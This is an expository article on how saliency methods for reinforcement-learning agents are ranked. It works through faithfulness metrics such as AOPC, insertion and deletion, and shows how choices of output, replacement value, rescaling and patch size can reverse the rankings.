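# How reliable are rankings of saliency methods for reinforcement-learning agents?

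## Saliency maps for game-playing agents and the scores used to rank them

A saliency map scores each feature of a neural network's input by its importance to the network's output. When the network plays a video game, the features are usually pixels, and the map appears as a heat map over the screen, for example bright on the ball and paddle and dark elsewhere. A saliency method, sometimes called an attribution method, is a procedure that produces such maps. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 32 works that make saliency maps for reinforcement-learning agents. The methods often mark different pixels on the same screen, so users have to choose between them. Researchers have proposed metrics to guide that choice, and most aim to measure faithfulness, or how well a map reflects what the network uses. A ranking of saliency methods is usually a table of faithfulness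 scores averaged over many inputs.

### What the agent computes

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives a state, takes an action, and gets a reward and a new state. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run. Most saliency experiments on agents use Atari 2600 games, where the state is the screen and the actions are joystick moves.

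Two network designs recur. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) outputs one q-value per action, an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in the current state, and the agent plays the action with the highest q-value. An actor-critic network outputs a probability for each action and, separately, an estimate of how good the state is, called its value. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) studied actor-critic agents. Each agent's network passed an 80-by-80 greyscale frame through four convolutional layers and a memory layer, then produced one output per action and one for the value.

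A q-value mixes two quantities. One is the state value, how good the situation is whatever the agent does next. The other is the advantage, how much better one action is than the average action in that state:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

Blanking out the score display may lower every q-value by the same amount without changing the agent's move. Whether the display was important then depends on whether importance means an effect on the q-values or on the choice of move. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, note that people who apply saliency maps to game-playing agents often ignore this ambiguity. Another difficulty they raise is that a decision can depend on much later rewards, which the current screen may not show.

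### How the methods arrive at a number

Huber and colleagues sort saliency methods into three families. Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer. Perturbation methods alter part of the input and measure how the output changes. Much of their appeal is that they work on any agent, because they need no access to the network's internals.

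The plain gradient has a known defect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, picks a baseline input x′ (for images, often a black one), moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

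IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores of all pixels then add up to F(x) − F(x′). Layer-wise relevance propagation follows a similar rule, which Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) call conservation in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. Each neuron splits its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, so the pixel scores sum to the output.

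Occlusion Sensitivity, introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), is the oldest and simplest of the perturbation methods. It slides a grey square over the image and records how far the output drops at each position. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) masks the image at random many times and scores each pixel by the average output over the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then greys out random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, giving more weight to images close to the original. The model's coefficients are the scores.

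SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), comes from game theory. It adds features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output, averaged over all possible orders. The number of possible feature sets doubles with each extra feature, so in practice people approximate the scores. Kernel SHAP samples sets of features and fits a weighted regression, much as LIME does, while Deep SHAP passes approximate values back through the network's layers.

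### All actions or the chosen one

Noise Sensitivity and SARFA come from work on agents, and the difference between them matters for any ranking that includes both. Noise Sensitivity is the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and some papers call it Perturbation Saliency. It blurs a small round region of the frame I to get a perturbed frame I′. Writing π(I) for the network's raw scores for all the actions, before it turns them into probabilities, the importance of the region is

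S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

That is half the sum of the squared changes over every action the agent could take. A second map, for the value estimate, uses ½ (V(I) − V(I′))².

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, objected that this marks features with no bearing on the move in question. In one of their chess positions, the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but taking it off the board lowers the value of every move, so the older formulas mark it as important. SARFA tries to isolate the chosen action â in two steps. It first converts the q-values to probabilities with a softmax and measures how much the perturbation lowers the probability of â:

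p(s) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a),  Δp = p(s) − p(s′)

It then applies a softmax to the other actions alone and computes D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) of the perturbed distribution from the original one. A large D means that the perturbation reshuffled the alternatives, and SARFA marks the feature down for it. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

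K = 1 / (1 + D),  S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In this example, an agent has three actions with q-values 2, 1 and 0, so it plays the first. The table shows the results of applying both formulas to the q-values after each of three perturbations.

| Effect of hiding the feature | New q-values | Noise Sensitivity | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action loses 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Only the chosen action loses 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
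| Only the second action gains 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Noise Sensitivity scores the feature in the top row far above the others, while SARFA gives it a score of zero. Both scores are calculated correctly. The feature in the top row changes how good the situation looks, and the one in the middle row changes the reason for the move. SARFA's second step is meant to suppress features like the one in the bottom row, but K is 0.94 there and barely lowers the score. In this example, at least, nearly all the difference between the methods comes from Δp.

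The original paper is a safer source for implementing SARFA than the appendix of Huber and colleagues, which gives K as the divergence itself, without the reciprocal. Taken literally, that formula would give higher scores to the features SARFA is designed to score lower.

### How the metrics score a map

Most faithfulness metrics turn the perturbation idea on the map itself: if the map is right, hiding the pixels it ranks highest should hurt the output most. Samek and colleagues set out the procedure in general form. Sort the regions of the image by their saliency, most relevant first. Replace the top region with random values, run the network and note the output. Then replace the next region as well, and carry on for L steps. The score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

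AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k = 0 to L, averaged over all images

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and f is the output for the class the network predicted. Suppose the output starts at 0.9. A map that brings it down to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in three steps has an AOPC of 0.475, while a map that brings it down to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 0.3. Both end at the same point, but the better map got there sooner. In their own experiments Samek and colleagues replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, about 16% of each image, and averaged over 5,040 images per data set. They also scored random orderings, a control that any useful method should beat.

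One can also run the procedure in reverse, hiding the least relevant regions first. If the map is good, the output should then barely change for many steps, so a smaller area is better. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, treat the two orders as separate metrics.

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two related metrics, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the most important pixels first and measures the area under the output curve, so a lower score is better. If AOPC and deletion use the same steps and replacement, AOPC equals the starting output minus the average height of the deletion curve, so the two metrics rank methods in the same order. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and reveals the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better.

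The deletion and insertion metrics favour different saliency maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion tests the network close to the real image, whereas insertion starts far from it, with an arbitrary blank. A spread-out map does well on insertion because it brings in secondary evidence early, and a sharp map does well on deletion. The paper uses this to explain why RISE does well on insertion while its own method, HSIC, does best on deletion. It also recommends deletion, the metric that favours its own method. The argument for deletion may still be sound, but other researchers have found reasons to prefer insertion.

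Huber and colleagues left deletion out of their Atari benchmark because it works too much like the perturbation methods they wanted to compare. For their insertion curve, they start from a fully perturbed screen and uncover 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the state. After each step, they feed the partly uncovered screen to the agent and record its output for the action it chose on the full screen. This test requires choosing which output to record and what to put in the covered pixels, and both choices can change which method ranks first.

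A different kind of metric, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, hides one pixel at a time and puts it back before hiding the next. It then takes the Pearson correlation between the saliency scores R and the changes in output Δ:

F = ρ(R, Δ), with Δᵢ = f(x) − f(xᵢ), averaged over all images

where xᵢ is the image with only pixel i perturbed. The authors called this metric simply "faithfulness", which invites confusion with the property it is supposed to measure. Because it never hides two pixels together, it misses evidence that the network holds in duplicate. If the output is the larger of two pixels and both equal 1, setting either one to zero changes nothing, and the metric treats both as irrelevant. A deletion curve would catch the drop once the second pixel went.

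### A check that rejects methods without ranking them

The parameter-randomization check tests whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned, without hiding any pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and computed a new map after each stage. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the others intact. A map that depends on the learned weights should change a great deal. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

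The result of the check can depend on how one compares the maps and on which images one uses. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and similarity measures that ignore sign stayed high, but the rank correlation that keeps the sign fell to zero almost at once. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. A failure is therefore good evidence against a method on the kind of data tested, and somewhat weaker evidence elsewhere. A pass is very little evidence for a method, because a map can change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels. For that reason, Huber and colleagues used the check only to find methods that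 do not work at all.

### Why nobody can simply look up the right answer

All these metrics are indirect because nobody has the true map for a network of realistic size, and human judgement cannot supply it. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that correctly marks the road loses points when it is scored against a box that a person drew around the car. The problem is worse with agents. When Greydanus and colleagues looked at their strong Pong agent lining up a shot, the map marked little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They explained this by the game's determinism: the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that beat this one opponent, so it had little need to watch the rest of the screen. That is plausible, but one cannot tell from the map alone whether the agent was ignoring the ball or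 the map was wrong.

Sundararajan and colleagues faced the same problem. Every empirical test they could think of mixed up three sources of error: the attribution method, the network, and the unnatural images that perturbation creates. They turned to axioms, formal properties that any good method should have, but axioms don't settle which method is best either. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight path between them. SHAP averages over the orders in which the variables can be added, and gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". Tomsett and colleagues add that a useless method that gives every pixel the same score can satisfy several of the proposed axioms.

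Tomsett and colleagues also tried to create true saliency maps by using images generated from known rules. They could do this only with very simple networks, and the results did not resemble those from complex ones.

### Reliable and valid are different things

We can check whether a metric is consistent even without a true map. Tomsett and colleagues borrow the terms "reliable" and "valid" from psychological testing. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results, for instance if it ranks the same methods in the same order from one image to the next. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

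Consistent rankings do not show that a metric measures faithfulness. Samek and colleagues compared the file sizes of heat maps as a secondary criterion, reasoning that a good map contains little clutter. Relevance propagation produced a smaller file than its two rivals for almost every image in three data sets. Few faithfulness metrics are likely to rank methods this consistently. Yet a map showing only a white dot in the corner would produce an even smaller file, and it would have nothing to do with the network. Inconsistent rankings are still a serious warning about a metric, and researchers can check for them without knowing the true map.

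Suppose a paper reports that method A beats method B on an Atari agent. The scores it compares are areas under a curve, averaged over some set of screens. The curve tracks one output of one trained network as pixels are removed or restored in steps of some size, with some filler in place of the missing pixels. Each method also ran with particular settings, which may have been tuned on the same metric that ranks it. The ranking could therefore reflect a difference between the two methods or just one of these choices.

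## Choosing which output to measure and what to put in place of hidden pixels

Changing the settings of an insertion or deletion test can reverse a ranking of saliency methods even when the agent, frames and maps stay the same. These settings include the output measured, the value that replaces hidden pixels, the step size, any rescaling of the curve, and how the test handles negative importance and stacked frames.

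### State value or advantage

In this example, a game has two features on the screen, the score and the ball, and the agent has two actions. The table gives the agent's q-values for each combination of visible features. The advantage here is the first action's q-value minus the mean of both actions' q-values.

| Visible features | Q-values | Advantage of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2 | 0 |
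| Score only | 8, 8 | 0 |
| Ball only | 4, 0 | 2 |
| Both | 10, 6 | 2 |

The agent plays the first action when it sees the full screen. In an insertion test, if the map puts the score first, that action's q-value goes from 2 to 8 to 10 and its advantage goes from 0 to 0 to 2. If the map puts the ball first, the q-value goes from 2 to 4 to 10 and the advantage goes from 0 to 2 to 2. The score-first map ranks higher by area under the q-value curve (7 versus 5), but the ball-first map ranks higher by area under the advantage curve (1.5 versus 0.5).

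Both results are correct. Showing the score adds 6 to both q-values, which changes the state value but not the advantage. Showing the ball adds 2 to one q-value and subtracts 2 from the other, which changes the advantage but not the state value. The q-value of the chosen action changes in both cases, and the score ranks higher on that measure only because 6 is more than 2.

Trained agents show the same split. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) introduced a network that estimates state value and advantage in separate streams. In the racing game Enduro, gradient maps for the value stream highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. Maps for the advantage stream highlighted little until a car was directly ahead. In Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues found that the policy map highlighted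 the agent's next target while the value map still highlighted an alien it had just shot.

The q-value is suited to explaining why the agent rates a situation highly, and the advantage to explaining why it chose a move. Huber and colleagues record both, using the q-value in place of the state value, though it is an imperfect substitute because it also contains the advantage. The mean q-value over all actions would be a better measure of the state value. In the example, this mean is 2, 8, 8 for the score-first map and 2, 2, 8 for the other.

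In the textbook definition, the advantage is an action's q-value minus the state value, which is the expected q-value under the agent's own policy. If the agent always plays its best action, the state value equals that action's q-value, so the advantage of the chosen action is always zero. Subtracting the mean over all actions instead avoids this. Wang and colleagues do so in their network, but to make training more stable. Huber and colleagues cite them for the definition without saying which version they used, but they report positive areas, which the textbook version cannot give for an agent that always plays its best action.

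Another option is a softmax over the q-values, which Puri and colleagues use inside SARFA. In the example, it gives the first action a probability of 0.5 until the ball appears and 0.98 afterwards, so it ranks the maps in the same order as the advantage does. It also keeps extreme q-values from dominating. But the softmax saturates. Doubling the gap between the two q-values from 4 to 8 raises the probability only from 0.98 to 0.9997, so a feature that strengthens an already clear preference gets almost no credit.

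If a plot of the q-values of all actions shows them rising and falling together, the test mostly measures state value. Measuring the advantage instead works poorly in the many frames where the choice of action hardly matters, because the advantage curve is then mostly noise and a random map does about as well as any other.

### What each replacement hides

A linear model shows why the replacement value matters. If the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, replacing pixel xᵢ with the value rᵢ lowers the output by

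wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

The ideal deletion order sorts the pixels by how much the output falls when each is replaced with the value r, so the order depends on r. Suppose the output is x₁ − 4x₂, where x₁ = 1 is a bright target and x₂ = 0 is a black spot where an enemy would appear. With black (r = 0), the output falls by 1 for the target and 0 for the empty spot, so the target comes first. With mid-grey (r = 0.5), it falls by 0.5 for the target and 2 for the empty spot, so the empty spot comes first.

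Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, make this argument in general form. For a linear model with zero as the replacement, the best order sorts pixels by weight times input, which is the order that Occlusion Sensitivity, RISE and Integrated Gradients all give. For random noise between 0 and 1 added to each pixel, they conclude that the plain gradient is best because it sorts by weight alone. Their proof gets the direction wrong. Such noise raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so starting with the most negative weights gives the lowest deletion score. Their main point still holds, because the ideal order depends only on the weights.

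They also tested more than 15 saliency methods on an ImageNet photo classifier, and the deletion ranking varied widely across 11 replacements. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show a similar effect with a classifier of handwritten digits. With uniform noise, layer-wise relevance propagation came last of three methods, scoring 25.19 against 23.94 for Kernel SHAP and 20.23 for the plain gradient (lower is better). With blurring it came first, scoring 19.31 against 24.87 and 22.96. Both replacements are common, so an author could pick the favourable one without doing anything unusual. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods across many settings.

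Huber and colleagues included black as a replacement for hidden pixels because most Atari backgrounds are close to black, so painting an object black deletes it. But painting black over a part of the screen that is already black changes nothing. If an agent moves into a lane because it is empty, a saliency map that correctly marks the empty lane doesn't score any higher for it. Long flat stretches in the curve are a sign of this problem.

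Replacing hidden pixels with grey changes both bright and dark pixels, but a grey square on a black screen adds a new object with sharp edges. Greydanus and colleagues warn that a grey square might make an image classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. If hiding an empty area changes the output a lot, the patch itself may be the cause.

They chose blur for their own method because it makes the agent less certain where the ball is without adding much that is new. It also leaves a smudge that tells the agent there is still a ball. Petsiuk and colleagues use blur for insertion because pixels revealed on a plain canvas can form misleading shapes, such as an oval patch that may look like a balloon. They reject it for deletion because a good classifier can fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. Blur is too weak if a fully blurred frame gives nearly the same output as the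 original.

Random noise hides both brightness and position without adding a particular colour. But in games where balls and bullets are only a few pixels wide, the agent may respond to specks of noise as if they were objects. The noise also varies, so the test needs several draws. If the ranking changes between draws, the differences between methods are too small to report.

### Frames the agent never met in training

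Training moves an agent's q-values towards the rewards that follow frames the game can produce. It doesn't directly constrain the agent's output on frames the game can't produce, such as a Pong screen half covered in noise, which are called off-distribution. When hiding pixels in a deletion test lowers the output, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar image.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tested the effect of scattered holes on image classifiers by removing pixels in random order. The holes alone lowered the output, whether they were filled with zeros or random noise. A saliency map that spreads its top pixels across the frame can therefore get a good deletion score without marking anything important.

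Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image lay from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Replacements that removed more information moved images further from the training data. About 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. Changing the replacement barely affected insertion rankings on one network, though it affected them somewhat more on another. They explain this stability by noting that insertion starts so far from real images that the top-ranked map is whichever one returns the network to familiar input fastest. Stable insertion rankings are therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

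They also found that the classifier made confident predictions for most images that contained only the replacement. The equivalent check for an agent is to look at its q-values on a fully covered frame. If the agent strongly prefers one action, the frame is not neutral.

No remedy is fully satisfactory. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two. ROAR retrains the model on images with pixels removed, which in reinforcement learning means training a new agent that may play differently from the one under study. ROAD fills each removed area using the surrounding pixels, because the area's shape can reveal what was there.

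More elaborate ways of filling in hidden pixels can restore the evidence they were meant to remove. In an example from Picard and colleagues, a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, and a generative model used to fill in the background paints more snow. They propose instead to generate a blank image for each network, optimized so that the input to the network's last layer is close to zero. This gave a better trade-off than the fixed replacements, but it makes the test depend on a separate optimization that may not find the best solution.

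A realistic frame can also carry information. In Breakout, the screen has no ball between losing one and serving the next, so painting out the ball produces something close to a real frame. Because the agent has learned what to do in that situation, its output reflects a different game state and not just missing information about the ball.

Picard and colleagues combined insertion and deletion by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. They tested this difference with ten replacements for hidden pixels and found that the rankings still depended on which one they used. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) computes the same difference with two replacements because such scores are sensitive to the settings.

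### Evidence from breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested several of these choices on an image classifier, not an agent. The classifier was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, and it sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They hid patches in four ways. Three replaced the pixels with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, removed the patch from the network's computation, so it needed no replacement value.

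The table shows deletion scores (lower is better) for a random order and three gradient-based methods.

| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

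Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM each lead in some columns, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the change of leader is weak evidence on its own. The comparison with the random order is stronger evidence. When black replaces the hidden pixels, all the methods score about the same as random, with HiResCAM slightly worse. With attention masking, the best two beat random by 0.176. The authors attribute the poor separation with black to off-distribution images.

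They had standardized the scans and used −10 for black, which lay outside the range of the test scans. Similarly, if an agent's preprocessing code subtracts the average brightness from each frame, zero means a mid-tone, not black. Attention masking avoids the problem for transformers, but the usual Atari agents are convolutional networks, which have no separate patches to leave out. The study covers only one task and one network, which classified 57% of the test scans correctly, but it shows that a random-map control can expose a bad replacement value before anyone interprets the ranking.

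### Rescaling that turns a curve upside down

Q-values vary greatly between frames. Huber and colleagues saw values around 1 in some Pac-Man states and around 50 in others, so a few frames can dominate an average. One obvious remedy is to rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1:

f(x) = (x − b) / (t − b)

where b is the output for the blank frame and t is the output for the original. This works only if t is larger than b. Suppose the blank frame has a q-value of 12 and the original has 10. An output of 8 then scores 2, and an output of 11 scores 0.5, so the lower output gets the higher score. On an insertion test, a map with the raw curve 12, 11, 10 beats one with 12, 8, 10, but after rescaling it loses.

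Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave the blank frame the higher value. They compared three treatments on 1,000 Pac-Man states, using 28 variants of Occlusion Sensitivity. The table shows the lowest and highest standard deviation of the area under the curve among the variants.

| Treatment | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 5.16–10.17 | 0.84–1.42 |
| Division by t | 1.14–2.06 | 1.99–3.78 |
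| Rescaling from 0 to 1 | 10.33–48.56 | 9.45–165.20 |

They chose the treatment with the lowest standard deviation for each output: division by t for q-values and no rescaling for advantages. This criterion is unreliable, because dividing every score by 100 would also divide the standard deviation by 100 without making the metric any more consistent. The two lower rows are easier to compare because both treatments make every curve end at 1, and the 0-to-1 version does much worse. Inversion is only part of the reason. Scores can also become extreme when b and t are close. If b is 9.9 and t is 10, for example, an output of 8 scores −19.

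Dividing by t also causes problems, because it inverts the curve when t is negative and inflates it when t is close to zero. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) uses division by the starting response only as a diagnostic, because the result becomes unstable when detection is weak. For its main comparisons, it groups images with similar starting responses. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) divides by the absolute value of the starting score plus a small constant, which prevents inversion but still gives great weight to images with weak starting scores. *Saliency-R1* (2026) still uses the 0-to-1 version for a vision-language model, which is safe as long as a blank image makes the model's answer less likely.

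Within a single frame, b and t are the same for every method, so a ranking doesn't need rescaling. It is simpler to rank the methods on their raw areas in each frame and then average the ranks. This prevents any single frame from dominating and any curve from flipping, but the result no longer shows how large the differences are. Anyone who does rescale should count the frames where b is at least as large as t and look for scores far outside the range from 0 to 1.

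### Patch size and number of steps

Small steps give a detailed curve but require more runs of the network. Huber and colleagues change 84 pixels at a time, so an 84-by-84 frame takes 84 steps. Poolpol and colleagues use steps of 5%, which would be about 353 pixels of such a frame. An Atari ball covers only a few pixels, so with 353-pixel steps, a map that ranks the ball's pixels first could get the same curve as one that ranks them around 300th.

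Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that removing only one or a few pixels at a time can have an adversarial effect, where a tiny change to the input changes the output disproportionately. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared three methods on image classifiers and found that Integrated Gradients lowered the output fastest at first and then stalled. The review attributes this to adversarial effects, which did not affect Occlusion Sensitivity or relevance propagation. A steep drop after a few pixels, followed by a plateau, is therefore a reason to repeat the test with larger patches.

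Patch size also affects how much a replacement hides. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) covered image segments with their own mean colour and found that this hid less than a single fixed colour did. The gap grew as the segments shrank, because a small segment is already nearly uniform, and the mean colour of a one-pixel segment is its original colour.

The ranking can also depend on where the curve stops. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied on the full deletion curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30% (0.110 to 0.117, again with overlapping intervals). *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least important pixels first and stops at 90%. An early cut-off focuses the test on the highest-ranked pixels and, for deletion, on frames that still resemble real ones. The full curve tests the whole ordering,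 including the order of pixels that hardly matter. If two methods' curves cross, a single area for each doesn't show where each method does better, so it is better to report the curves themselves.

### Negative importance

Some features lower the output, and saliency methods differ in whether they show this with a negative score or report only the size of the effect. Suppose three features contribute +5, +1 and −4 to a q-value that starts at 0. Inserting them in order of signed importance gives the curve 0, 5, 6, 2. Inserting them in order of size gives 0, 5, 1, 2, which has a much smaller area under it, although both maps give the correct size of each contribution.

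Ranking features by signed score suits a test of which features support the chosen action, but it puts methods such as Noise Sensitivity at a disadvantage because squaring the changes discards their sign. Ranking by absolute score for every method is fairer for testing which features matter in either direction, but the test should then also use the absolute change in output. Setting negative scores to zero is a poor compromise for insertion because it ties harmful features with irrelevant ones, making their order arbitrary. An insertion curve that rises above the original output and then falls suggests that negative features are affecting the result, although off-distribution frames can produce the same shape.

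An experiment by Poolpol and colleagues shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of this choice. To compare Grad-CAM with methods that ignore the predicted class, they averaged its maps over all classes and replaced positive-only gradients with absolute ones. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. Because they made both changes at once, the worse score cannot be attributed to the treatment of signs alone.

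### Stacked frames

A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so many agents receive a stack of several recent frames. Hiding the same position in every frame is simple and works for objects that stand still. Huber and colleagues apparently did this, since 84 pixels are 1.2% of one 84-by-84 frame and a much smaller share of a stack. But a moving ball is in a different position in each frame, so hiding one position removes the ball from only one frame.

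Hiding pixels only in the newest frame tests what that frame adds to the earlier ones. The agent can still estimate the ball's position from the earlier frames, and a ball that suddenly vanishes may be off-distribution. Treating every pixel in every frame as a separate feature can distinguish position from movement, but there are then several times as many features to score.

Agents with a memory layer raise the same problem. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame and left the earlier ones intact, so their Pong agent could still have remembered the ball. This may partly explain why the saliency map marked little besides the paddle as the agent lined up a shot. Memory does not always keep the method from detecting the ball, though, because the map did mark the ball once the shot was on its way. In a separate test, they shrank the contents of the memory by 1% and found that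 the agent's policy was most sensitive to this just before the ball reached the paddle. When hiding an apparently essential object barely changes the output, the next step is to remove it from every frame along its path, including the frames that fed the agent's memory.

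## Testing whether a metric ranks methods consistently

A faithfulness metric may rank the same saliency methods differently from one input to the next, even when the output, the replacement value and every other setting are fixed. Tomsett and colleagues test for this with a statistic from psychological testing, where researchers check whether different examiners get the same results from the same battery of tests. The saliency methods correspond to the tests, and each input corresponds to an examiner, or rater.

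### Each input as a rater

To apply the test, make a map of one input with every method, score the maps with the metric, and convert the scores to ranks, with 1 for the best. Do the same for all the other inputs, then compute Krippendorff's alpha from the ranks:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here the average squared difference between a method's ranks on two inputs. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, the average squared difference between any two ranks in the table, regardless of method. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every input and about 0 if the rankings are random.

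In this example, the metric ranks methods A, B and C in three game states. The order is ABC in the first two states and ACB in the third.

| Method | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

The observed disagreement is the mean of the last column, 0.44. The nine ranks form 36 pairs, of which 18 differ by 1, nine differ by 2 and nine are equal, so the expected disagreement is (18 × 1 + 9 × 4) / 36 = 1.5. Alpha is 1 − 0.44/1.5, or about 0.70. If the ranking in the third state is CBA instead, the observed disagreement rises to 1.78 and alpha falls to about −0.19.

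With many inputs and no ties, alpha is almost exactly the average Spearman rank correlation between the method rankings on pairs of inputs. An alpha of 0.1 therefore means the ranking on one input is nearly useless for predicting the ranking on another.

Alpha can be near zero even when the rankings follow a pattern. For example, it is about zero if half the frames rank three methods in the order A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. That could happen if A worked better when the agent attacks and C when it retreats. A histogram of each method's ranks would show the pattern, and so would a separate alpha for each kind of situation.

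A high alpha can also mislead. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable, though there is no strict limit. Suppose a metric orders methods A and B at random but always ranks a random-map control last. Alpha for all three is about 0.75, even though the metric doesn't distinguish A from B. Without the control, alpha is about zero. It is therefore best to leave controls out of the calculation and report separately how often each method beats them.

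### Results on one image classifier

Tomsett and colleagues ran the test on a small convolutional classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier got 86% of the test images right. They compared four saliency methods on all 10,000 test images: the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Deep SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a form of relevance propagation. They used an edge detector as a control.

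For the AOPC metric, they hid up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels one after another, starting with either the most or the least relevant. For the Pearson metric of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, they hid 100 randomly chosen pixels one at a time. They replaced each hidden pixel with either the mean of the data set or a random colour. The table shows some of the alphas.

| Metric | Mean, with edge detector | Random colour, with edge detector | Mean, without | Random colour, without |
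|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson metric | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The highest value, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and it drops to 0.37 without the edge detector. Replacing pixels with random colours sharply lowered alpha when the most relevant pixels were replaced first, perhaps because random colours add noise to each score. It raised alpha when the least relevant pixels were replaced first, which the authors found hard to explain.

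The average scores were just as inconsistent across settings. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input scored best with the mean as the replacement, and SHAP scored best with a random colour. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best, SHAP third and gradient times input last.

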